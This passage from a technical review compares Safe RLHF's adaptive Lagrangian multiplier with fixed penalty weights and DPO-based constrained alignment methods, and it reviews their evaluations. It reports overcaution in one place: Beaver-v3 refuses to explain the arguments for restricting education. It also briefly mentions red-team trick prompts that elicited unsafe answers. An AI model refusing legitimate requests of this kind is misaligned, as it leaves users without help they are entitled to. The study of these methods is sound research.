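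A model trained with a weight of 0.5 would help with the request half the time, while one trained with a weight of 1 would practically never help. Dai and colleagues tested seven fixed weights, including 0.5 and 1 but nothing in between, though their scores have different units. The curvature formula explains the sharp change. At λ*, the variance of the cost is 0.64, so the average cost falls by 0.64/0.1 = 6.4 points per unit of λ. Raising λ by 0.01 lowers compliance by about 3 percentage points.

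With β = 1, λ* would be about 1.19, and a weight of 1 would give 27% compliance, much closer to the target. In practice, reward and cost scores often differ by several points between responses and β is around 0.1, so the exact optimum could be even more sensitive to the weight than in the example. But training runs stop well short of that optimum, so their behavior probably changes more gradually with the weight.

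*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compares weights around a computed λ* for two 3-billion-parameter models. It uses best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest R − λC. The selected responses exceeded the cost limit at smaller weights, and met it at larger weights but were somewhat less helpful. Best-of-N only approximates the reweighted policy, so these results support the predicted pattern rather than the exact formula.

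### What it costs to find the weight by hand

Because the average cost falls steadily as λ rises, a developer can search for λ* by bisection. In the example, repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1 means trying 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and then 0.5625, where compliance is 22%, slightly over the limit. However, the developer has to know a range that contains λ*, and each try is a complete training run, whereas an adaptive multiplier searches within a single run.

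Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, measure this difference on problems much smaller than training a language model. They wanted a network to use at most 50% of its parameters, and finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven training runs. An earlier study of the same problem needed only one run with a constrained method.

In another experiment, they trained a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of 70%, whereas 15 of 20 learning rates for the multiplier did. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow fast enough. Accuracy was 84% with the adaptive multiplier and 74% with the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable penalty between 1 and 2.15,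 which is consistent with the theory.

Ramirez and colleagues also point out that a fixed weight determines which trade-off the training aims for, while the multiplier's learning rate affects only how well training reaches a stated limit, b. Anyone can also see whether training has failed by comparing the average cost with b. That advantage matters only if b is meaningful. For a learned harm score with arbitrary units, a developer may find a threshold as hard to justify as a weight. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be more suitable when the quantity is a proxy without a clear threshold.

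### Without the KL penalty

The KL penalty makes the best policy unique for each weight. If β were zero in the example, the best policy would always comply when λ is below 0.5 and always refuse when λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the correct weight, both responses would have the same net score. Every compliance rate would then be optimal, so the weight would not determine the correct policy, which complies 20% of the time.

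*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this causes trouble. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible at the base, but it can't stay at the base for two steps in a row.

Suppose a step at the base earns 1 point and a step in either region earns a fixed weight. If both weights are above 1, the agent does best by staying in a single region forever. If the weights are equal and below 1, it returns to the base after every visit and spends half its time there, which leaves a quarter for each region on average. If the weights differ, it has no reason to visit the less valuable region. The right policy is optimal only when both weights are exactly 1, and then it ties with every other policy.

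In such a problem, an adaptive multiplier can do more than a fixed weight. As the multipliers rise and fall, the agent switches between policies, and its behavior over time can satisfy requirements that none of those policies meets alone. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, and they keep updating the multipliers while the agent is working. They prove that the agent meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. Strong duality holds here too, so it doesn't by itself make a fixed weight sufficient. In RLHF, a developer who releases only the final copy of the model loses any benefit from switching, but the KL penalty removes the ties that made switching necessary.

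### What changes for a neural network

A neural network can't represent every distribution over responses. Li and colleagues note that a problem that is concave in the policy, so that every local maximum is global, is no longer concave in the network's parameters. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* leaves extending its guarantees to neural network policies for future work.

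*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) addresses this with the parametrization gap, ν, which measures how far a policy can be from the closest policy the network can represent. Strong duality then holds approximately, with an error of order ν. A network trained at the best multiplier can miss both the best reward and the cost limit by amounts of order √ν. When ν is small, √ν is much larger. If ν were 0.01, for example, √ν would be 0.1. These bounds also contain constants, and ν is hard to measure for a language model, so a developer can't use them to calculate how far over the limit a particular model might be.

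*ConstrainedSQL* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to models that turn questions into database queries. It trains them with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. If the network can represent every policy, the duality gap is again zero, even though the problem isn't convex in the parameters.

The best multiplier for a network may also differ from the λ* calculated for unrestricted policies. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* reports experiments in which models trained with a multiplier computed once in advance undershot small safety targets and overshot large ones. A multiplier that responds to the trained model's measured cost can correct such errors, which is a practical advantage over computing λ* from the reference model's responses. The corrected value could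 still serve as a fixed weight in another run.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no fixed weight works. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. A penalty weight below 1 puts the optimum at x = π/2, which violates the limit, and a weight above 1 puts it at x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible objective value. No weight makes the correct answer, x = arcsin ε, the only optimum. Plain gradient updates to x and the multiplier also fail to converge to this answer, but they converge to it when a damping term steadies the multiplier.

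Unlike the solver in this example, a language model can randomize. If the solver could choose x = π/2 with probability ε and x = 0 otherwise, the average of sin x would be exactly ε, and the average of cos x would be lower than at arcsin ε. Randomizing between two policies fills in the dents in the trade-off curve that fixed weights can't reach. A network that can closely imitate such mixtures should leave only small dents, as the bounds in terms of ν express.

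The equivalence is between the best policies for two objectives, but Safe RLHF's short training runs may not reach either policy. A run that starts with a low penalty and increases it later could therefore finish with a different model from one that used the final weight throughout. The theory neither predicts nor rules out that the adaptive run's model would be better.

Safe RLHF also scales the KL penalty with λ, which further complicates comparisons. The 2023 version amounts to maximizing R − λC with a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2. If β is 0.1, the coefficient is 0.1 when λ is 1 and 0.5 when λ is 9. A run with a KL coefficient of 0.1 that maximizes R − νC, where ν is now the fixed weight, would match a settled Safe RLHF run only at λ = 1. At other values of λ, the developer would have to match the KL coefficient as well as the weight.

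### When no policy can meet the limit

If the threshold in the example were −1.2, every policy would exceed it by at least 0.2, because even constant refusal has an average cost of −1. The slope of g would be −0.2 or steeper everywhere, so g would have no minimum, and the additive update would raise λ by at least 0.2α at every training step. A threshold of exactly −1 causes a milder form of the same problem. Constant refusal meets this threshold, but no policy has a lower average cost, so Slater's condition fails. As λ grows, the average cost approaches −1 but never reaches it.

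Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. With Safe RLHF's loss, the multiplier can keep growing even when some policy meets the limit, because the constant KL weight keeps the policy from going beyond the reference model reweighted by exp(−2C/β). With β = 2 in the example, compliance can't fall below 12%, so the average cost can't fall below −0.76. A threshold of −0.8 would then be out of reach, although constant refusal satisfies it and the ordinary Lagrangian would reach it at λ ≈ 2.7. If the developers cap the multiplier, it rises to the cap and stays there (saturation), and the run continues with an effectively fixed weight.

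## Human and model evaluations of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues found that Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. Beaver-v3, the product of three rounds of Safe RLHF, did so for 2.45%, and human judges also found it more helpful. Each round also included new prompts, new labels and more training, so the results show that the whole procedure worked but not how much of the gain came from the adjustable penalty.

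### The three-round experiment

A local data company recruited the annotators. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed a test that required them to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the annotations they checked.

The project's annotators also labeled the finished models' responses as safe or unsafe, which produced the 53.08% and 2.45% figures. They applied the same definition of harm that the cost model had learned from their labels, and outsiders with a different definition might get different numbers. Annotators following the same rules for *BeaverTails* agreed on only about 82% of the safety labels, so the decimals in 2.45% mean little. But that much disagreement can't explain a drop of 50 percentage points.

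The evaluation prompts came from three sources. The team wrote some to cover the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets that it had kept out of training, and held back a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks on its own models. The model had not trained on the held-back prompts, but it had trained on other attacks by the same researchers.

For the head-to-head tests, judges compared two models' responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues converted the win rates between all pairs of models into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the differences matter. On the usual scale, a lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of

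$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

They set Alpaca-7B's score to 1000. Beaver-v3's lead over it, with the win rate that each lead implies, was as follows:

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +363.86 (about 89%) | +237.98 (about 80%) |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 (about 80%) | +268.31 (about 82%) |

Both kinds of judge preferred Beaver-v3 on both qualities, though the human judges saw a much larger gain in helpfulness than GPT-4 did.

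GPT-4 graded each pair of responses on a ten-point scale. Its instructions for harmlessness listed the same 14 categories that the annotators used, but also told it to give higher scores to responses that follow the user's instructions and to expect safe responses to add helpful information. Its harmlessness score therefore partly measures helpfulness, so bare refusals should score lower. On politics, however, the instructions told it to give credit for skillfully avoiding a controversial discussion.

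Alpaca-7B was an easy model to beat. When Ji and colleagues tested four models on 140 hostile prompts for *BeaverTails*, both Alpaca models did poorly, while Vicuna-7B, another small chat model built on LLaMA, was about as safe as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. After one round of PPO-Lagrangian, their own model had win rates over Alpaca-7B of about 86% for helpfulness and 83% for harmlessness, at least as high as those implied by Beaver-v3's GPT-4 scores after three rounds. The prompts and calculations may differ, so the later rounds may still have helped, but a win rate against such a weak opponent is a poor measure of their progress.

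To track changes between rounds, Dai and colleagues trained another reward model and cost model on a balanced sample of data from all three rounds. On test data, the reward model predicted 73.95% of the helpfulness preferences. The cost model predicted 70.44% of the harmlessness preferences and 85.83% of the safety labels. By these models' scores, Alpaca-7B's responses were split almost evenly between costs above and below zero. The first two rounds lowered the responses' costs, and the third raised their rewards while keeping most of them safe.

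Dai and colleagues attribute the third round's results to the multiplier, which they say shifted training toward helpfulness because the model was already safe enough. That is plausible, but the third round also ran for an extra epoch, halved the weight on supervised training and used new prompts. The automatic scores are also weak evidence because the two models that produced them were trained on the same project's annotations as the reward and cost models used in training, so they probably share some of those models' errors.

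### What the prompts leave out

None of the three sources was a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. A model that had learned to refuse anything sensitive could have scored well on harmlessness, and only the helpfulness judgments might have revealed the problem. Benchmarks such as *XSTest* test directly for this kind of excessive refusal.

In one published example, Beaver-v2 responded to a request to explain the advantages of restricting access to education by listing several. Beaver-v3 refused the same request on the grounds that restricting education goes against the principle of equitable education. Dai and colleagues present the first answer as a successful attack and the second as the repair, but a student preparing for a debate might find the first answer more useful.

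Other examples are clearer improvements. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 said it could not answer, then discussed concealed knives and semiautomatic guns anyway. Beaver-v3 declined without naming a weapon and suggested contacting the police, or a crisis center for personal problems. Refusals that include a paragraph of advice may help explain how a model could become less willing to comply and still gain so much on helpfulness, since on a set of prompts like this one the helpfulness score partly measures how well a model declines.

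The experiment also covered only single questions, with no follow-ups. The answers may also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues found a few prompts on which their trained model still helped with harmful requests, and they attribute this largely to the temperature.

### What each comparison isolates

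Dai and colleagues also trained several alternatives to Safe RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each with Alpaca-7B. These runs provide better evidence about which part of the method matters.

| Alternative | What differs from Safe RLHF |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B with no further training | Everything |
| PPO on a single preference | The labels, the separate cost model and the multiplier |
| Safety classifier as the cost | The harm score |
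| Fixed weights | The multiplier, and possibly the effective strength of the KL penalty |

For the single-preference run, annotators rejudged the first round's responses by choosing the better one overall, and the team trained on those choices with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved noticeably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators also agreed with each other less often than when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, and the share of annotations that researchers approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%. These noisier labels could account for much of the difference even if the multiplier had no effect.

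The classifier run kept the multiplier but replaced the cost model with the raw output of a network trained only to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Again, harmlessness improved far less. *BeaverTails* gives numbers for a similar test, in which the cost was either the average or the maximum of 14 classifiers' probabilities, one for each category of harm. The maximum gave a harmlessness win rate of 64.50% over Alpaca-7B, better than the 59.07% for the average but below single-preference PPO, which had no multiplier.

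An adjustable penalty based on a poor harm score was therefore worse than no adjustable penalty. Ji and colleagues suggest that a response flagged in several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than one flagged in a single category, which would make the average misleading. Scale may also matter, because the classifiers' probabilities range only from 0 to 1, while the cost model's scores spread over several points. With the same settings, the classifiers would have had much less influence on both the policy and the multiplier.

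### Seven fixed weights

Only one of these comparisons is directly relevant to whether the weight should adapt. Dai and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models but trained on R − νC, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each resulting model with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness.

The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues report that both models improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF. They plot the win rates without giving the numbers and don't describe any repeat runs, so it is hard to tell how far the gap exceeds normal variation between training runs.

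The weights are widely spaced. The second is 50 times the first, the last is ten times the one before it, and even in the useful range each weight is at least double the previous one. In principle, some fixed weight should match a multiplier that has settled, so a value such as 0.7 or 1.4 might have performed as well as the adaptive multiplier.

The highest weights may also have failed for a reason other than the balance between helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF divides its combined loss by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed-weight runs doesn't include this division. At ν = 100, a cost of 3 points becomes a penalty of 300. Unless the code rescaled these scores, they would have far outweighed the KL penalty and made training unstable. A fairer test would fix the weight at the value where the multiplier settled and use a matching KL penalty, but Dai and colleagues report no such run.

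In the experiment, none of seven guessed penalty weights, spread over four orders of magnitude, matched one adaptive run. The adaptive method would therefore be useful to a developer who doesn't know the right weight, although it has its own settings to choose, including the threshold, the starting multiplier and the multiplier's learning rate. Dai and colleagues changed each of these three at least once between rounds.

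### Newer labels and newer base models

The same laboratory later reran the method in a way that separates the effect of the data somewhat better. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues started from three models that had all learned to follow instructions from the Alpaca data: Alpaca1, built on the original LLaMA, Alpaca2, built on Llama 2, and Alpaca3, built on Llama 3. They trained each one in three ways and measured how often it beat its own starting point. Each cell gives the win rate for helpfulness, then for harmlessness:

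| Starting model | PPO-Lagrangian, older separate labels | Ordinary RLHF, newer single labels | PPO-Lagrangian, newer separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

The last column has the best results in every case, which Ji and colleagues take as support for separate labels and the Lagrangian method. But ordinary RLHF with the newer data beat PPO-Lagrangian with the older data on both helpfulness and harmlessness for all three models. Replacing the data while keeping the same method raised the harmlessness win rate by 30 points for Alpaca2 and 15 for Alpaca3. Switching from ordinary RLHF to the Lagrangian method on the newer data added between 0.4 and 5.9 points, and that switch changed the labels as well as the algorithm.

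One likely reason is that the older *BeaverTails* responses all came from Alpaca-7B, while the newer dataset includes responses from all three models. A cost model should be more accurate on the kind of text it was trained on. Better data made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm in most of these runs.

### Images and text

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about pictures. They collected images of 20 kinds of harm through a search engine, used a language model to write prompts about them, and gathered responses to about 32,000 prompts. On their safety scale, which runs from −3 to 3, a basic refusal gets 0 or 1, and a response that adds warnings and guidance gets 2 or 3. This scale rewards a model for explaining itself rather than simply declining, which the original safe and unsafe labels did not.

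The team trained three models of about 7 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of prompts, with GPT-4o choosing between each trained model and its starting point. These are the average win rates across the five sets:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

All 30 of the individual win rates are above 50%, though the lowest, for LLaVA-1.6's safety on one test set, is only 53.4%. The paper reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These seem to be increases relative to a 50% win rate, which would mean that the trained model wins about 67% of comparisons.

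Training for safety alone sometimes produced safer models than Safe RLHF-V did. LLaVA-1.5 trained with DPO on only the safety preferences had a higher safety win rate than the Safe RLHF-V version on all five test sets. This is expected, since Safe RLHF-V maximizes helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit.

Ji and colleagues use GPT-4o both to label the data, citing its agreement with human annotators, and to judge the results. This calls for some caution, because GPT-4o may rate a model trained on its preference labels more highly than people would.

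The study also repeats the comparison between fixed and adaptive weights on Qwen2-VL-7B. When the team held the multiplier at its starting value, the win rates rose and then fell as that value increased, and extreme values led to gibberish. When they let the multiplier adapt, both win rates stayed near 70% whatever the starting value. This is better evidence for adaptation than the original comparison with seven fixed weights because it shows that the adaptive method tolerates a poor starting value, though not that it beats a well-chosen fixed weight. Ji and colleagues say that a fixed multiplier needs a carefully assigned value to do well on both qualities, so such a value may exist.

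Safe RLHF put an upper cap on the multiplier because the simple update could make the model collapse. The cost model also needed far more data than the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model's accuracy was 82.2%, while the cost model ranked responses correctly 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model's ranking accuracy reached 80.4%, and it gave 89.7% of responses a cost with the correct sign. With too few labels, the multiplier could therefore respond mostly to noise.

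### Tests by other groups

Researchers outside the Peking University laboratory have mostly trained Safe RLHF as a baseline for their own methods, so they had no particular reason to tune it well. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, still found that it produced large gains. They used it to train Llama-3.2-3B on the *BeaverTails* preferences, then had GPT-4 compare the result with the starting model on 100 unseen prompts. The Safe RLHF model won 76 comparisons and lost 16 on helpfulness; it won 77 and lost 6 on harmlessness.

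They also used prompts from Safe RLHF's public code, which cover eight kinds of harm. On these prompts, the trained model won 62.65% of the comparisons, tied 31.33% and lost 6.02%. These percentages correspond to 83 prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues replicated the method loosely. They used a simpler algorithm than PPO and trained the cost model without safety labels, so its zero point had no fixed meaning. The method still helped, which suggests that it doesn't depend on every detail of the original. However, they didn't include a run with a fixed weight, so the result supports the overall approach rather than the adaptive multiplier.

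Their own method keeps the multiplier but requires a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty about the average cost. It beat their Safe RLHF model by 55 to 30 on helpfulness and by 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the remaining comparisons tied. The harmlessness result is statistically borderline for a sample of 100. Both methods used the same reward and cost models, so the comparison isolates the effect of the constraint. There was no sign that the stricter constraint made the model less helpful on these prompts.

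*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where training with the original constraint, a limit on average cost, did not make the model any safer. The model's average cost was already below zero before this training, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, started with Alpaca-7B, which had plenty of room to improve, and lowered the threshold to −3 after the first round.

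*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the least favorable results for Safe RLHF. Its method replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the threshold. Human judges compared the two methods' responses to 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the models into unsafe answers. They preferred the fixed-penalty model by 602 to 503 on helpfulness and by 677 to 455 on harmlessness. But the researchers also built a new cost model from 2,500 labeled examples that included such attempts, so the better results could come from that model, from the fixed penalty or from both.

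The same study casts doubt on Safe RLHF's cost model. The model rated only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses to 1,000 prompts as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of about 85% that Dai and colleagues measured. The prompts may have been too unlike the cost model's training data, or the study's researchers may have interpreted its scores on a different scale. If the cost model had rated so few responses as safe during the original training, the average cost could hardly have met the threshold.

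Of Safe RLHF's responses to 120 new trick prompts, 98 were unsafe, compared with 14 of the fixed-penalty model's. These ratings came from the rival team's cost model, which was trained on similar material, so the difference is probably exaggerated. Even so, Safe RLHF's failure rate was 82% on these prompts and 2.45% on Dai and colleagues' evaluation set, which suggests that the original figure describes that set much better than it predicts how the model responds to attacks by outsiders.

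## Comparisons with methods based on preference pairs or a precomputed multiplier

PPO-Lagrangian has to generate and score new responses throughout training, with several large networks in memory. In theory, though, a single weight λ* leads to the right policy, so developers could find that weight some other way and then train with less compute and memory. Several groups have tried this while keeping Safe RLHF's goal of maximizing reward under a limit on average cost. Most replace PPO with DPO, which trains on stored preference pairs. Their methods differ mainly in how they find λ.

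### Relabeling the pairs

DPO needs pairs with a single winner. Under a cost limit, the winner should usually be the response with the higher net score, R − λC, but annotators ranked helpfulness and harm separately. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) solves this by relabeling the data. Constrained DPO (C-DPO) scores both responses in each stored pair with a reward model and a cost model, then samples a winner using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for the two net scores.

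Suppose a full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. The full answer wins 88% of the time at λ = 0, 60% at λ = 0.4, and 12% at λ = 1.

After training on the relabeled pairs, C-DPO estimates the new model's average cost and raises or lowers λ by the usual additive rule. It then relabels the data and trains again. The multiplier still responds to measured harm, but each update requires another DPO run.

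### Solving for the multiplier first

Huang and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by finding λ before they train the policy. Their method minimizes the dual function, estimated from the reference model's responses. Take n prompts with m stored responses to each, and let R_ij and C_ij be the reward and cost of response j to prompt i. The whole search is then a problem in one variable:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta\log\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{(R_{ij}-\lambda C_{ij})/\beta}\right)+\lambda b\right]$$

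The slope of the function in brackets is

$$b-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}\,C_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{(R_{ij}-\lambda C_{ij})/\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{(R_{ik}-\lambda C_{ik})/\beta}}$$

Weighting the stored responses by w_ij approximates the best policy for that λ, and the double sum estimates that policy's average cost. The search adjusts λ until this estimate equals b, or sets λ to zero if the estimate at λ = 0 is already below b. Each step only reweights stored scores, so developers can try other limits without generating new responses.

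Huang and colleagues set the limit relative to the reference model, requiring the average cost to fall by a given margin. This suits a cost model trained only on comparisons, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the margin. Developers still have to decide the size of the margin.

The calculation needs many responses per prompt. With β = 0.1, a response whose net score is half a point higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so one or two responses can dominate the estimate for a prompt. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the computed λ was too high, especially for strict limits. The number of prompts mattered less, and λ was stable by about 600 prompts.

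Huang and colleagues offer two versions of the training step. MoCAN relabels pairs using R − λ*C, as C-DPO does, but runs DPO only once. PeCAN is for developers who have preference data but no reward or cost model. It trains one DPO model on the helpfulness pairs and another on the harmlessness pairs, and uses β log(π/π_ref) from each model as a score. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which they attribute mainly to less accurate scores.

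To test the calculation, they trained MoCAN models at eight values of λ between 0.1 and 2 and compared each model's measured reduction in cost with the predicted one. At λ = 0.75, the prediction was 2.82 points and the 95% confidence interval for the measured reduction was 2.49 to 3.07. The prediction fell within the interval for six of the eight models, and the other two were slightly safer than predicted. That is a good result for a number computed before training, but the same cost model supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so the test doesn't show that people would find the models safer by the same amount.

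*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* solves the same one-variable problem by binary search but doesn't train the policy. Its method, LARA, uses the resulting λ in best-of-N sampling, choosing from 20 responses per question. The researchers computed λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They then repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes, and used a λ near the top of the range as a precaution.

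Calculating the multiplier in advance can also reveal that a limit is unrealistic. For best-of-20 sampling from Llama-3.2-3B, a threshold of −3 required no penalty. The required λ was about 0.6 at −4, 1.7 at −4.25 and 17 at −4.5, and −5 was unreachable in the search. With PPO-Lagrangian, developers might discover this only after the multiplier has climbed during an expensive run.

LARA can also guide the choice of each token, but only as a heuristic, because its calculation applies to complete responses. All three token-level methods in the study received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model than the unguided model did.

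### Helpfulness first, then harm

The remaining methods do without separate reward and cost models. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, use the fact that the exponential in the closed-form policy splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{proportional to }\pi_r(y|x)}\; e^{-\lambda C(x,y)/\beta}$$

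The first factor gives the best policy for helpfulness alone, π_r. The second has the form of an ordinary DPO problem with π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the coefficient. The resulting method, SACPO, trains on helpfulness pairs first and harmlessness pairs second. The order doesn't matter in theory, and the two orders usually gave similar results in practice. The clearest gap appeared when harmlessness came first and the helpfulness stage then used a coefficient of 0.01, which only weakly keeps the model close to its safety-trained version.

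SACPO has no rule for finding λ. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values, arguing that updating λ during training takes too long and that measurements of a model's safety are too noisy to guide the updates. Their variant P-SACPO requires fewer training runs. It trains one model with a deliberately high λ, then averages its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model. Adjusting the proportions changes the balance between helpfulness and safety without further training.

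*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also begins by training π_r on helpfulness pairs. Its method, PD-DPO, then rearranges the closed-form policy to express the cost:

$$C(x,y)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)\right)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for harm comparisons eliminates Z_λ, which is the same for both responses. The difference in reward remains, but π_r already encodes it as a difference in β log(π_r/π_ref). With y_w as the more harmful response and y_l as the less harmful one, the loss is

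$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

The reference model cancels out of this expression, leaving

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_r(y_l|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_r(y_w|x)}\right]\right)$$

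This is identical to SACPO's loss for the harmlessness stage when that stage uses DPO, so the two methods have the same objective for a fixed λ.

What PD-DPO adds is a rule for updating λ. After each round of training, annotators say whether a sample of responses is safe, with several votes on each response. The algorithm converts the share of "unsafe" votes for each response into log-odds and averages these to get an estimated cost ĉ. It then sets

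$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\big(2\rho,\;\max(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,\hat c_k)\big)$$

Here η is a step size and 2ρ is a cap. With enough data and rounds, the result provably comes arbitrarily close to the best policy within the limit. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, and it requires restrictions on the policy that were left out of the experiments.

In those experiments they mostly kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Because collecting votes during training is expensive, their adaptive version started from the λ = 2 model and used a released Beaver cost model in place of annotators. It ran for only 20 steps.

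SafeDPO (Kim et al., 2025) needs no multiplier. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, it swaps the winner and loser in each helpfulness pair where the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs ordinary DPO. This requires training only one model, but it makes less use of the information about harm. The paper attributes SafeDPO's weaker results in its tests to this limited use.

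### Head-to-head results

The table compares the new methods with Safe RLHF. "Released" means the researchers downloaded a Beaver model, and "retrained" means they ran Safe RLHF themselves. If a study reports only which method had the better overall balance, both columns show that result.

| Comparison | Base model | Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Training cost of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
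| C-DPO (λ = 1) and released Beaver-v1 | Llama-2-7B for C-DPO, Alpaca-7B for Beaver | Reward and cost models | Reward of 2.90 against 0.39 | Cost of −9.47 against −11.64 | One 40 GB GPU |
| C-DPO (λ = 0.4) and released Beaver-v1 | As above | As above | Reward of 4.26 against 0.39 | Cost of −0.58 against −11.64 | One 40 GB GPU |
| SACPO and released Beaver-v1, v2 and v3 | Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | SACPO better | SACPO better | One helpfulness run, plus one safety run per λ |
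| MoCAN and released Beaver-v1 | Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 Turbo | Depends on λ | MoCAN better at equal helpfulness | About 15 hours on one 48 GB GPU |
| PD-DPO and released Beaver-v3, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 reward and cost models, GPT-4 | Beaver-v3 better overall | Beaver-v3 better overall | One 96 GB GPU |
| PD-DPO and released Beaver-v3, TruthfulQA prompts | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 reward and cost models | PD-DPO better overall | PD-DPO better overall | One 96 GB GPU |
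| LARA and retrained Safe RLHF, BeaverTails prompts | Llama-3.2-3B | Later Beaver reward and cost models, GPT-4o-mini | Safe RLHF better overall | Safe RLHF better overall | No policy training |

The C-DPO comparison is the least fair. Its model started from Llama 2, while Beaver-v1 descends from the older LLaMA, so some of the extra reward may come from a better starting point. Beaver-v1 was also much safer than the limit of zero average cost required, while C-DPO with λ = 0.4 barely met that limit. At λ = 1 the costs were closer, with C-DPO about 2.5 points higher on reward and about 2.2 points higher on cost. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because their goal was the highest reward within the limit, but someone who wanted the safest model would choose Beaver-v1.

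MoCAN was also compared with only the first Beaver model, Beaver-v1. The two models are otherwise more closely matched, since both started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and MoCAN used Beaver-v1's reward and cost models. SACPO's comparison was harder because it included Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3, which were trained with additional rounds of prompts and labels.

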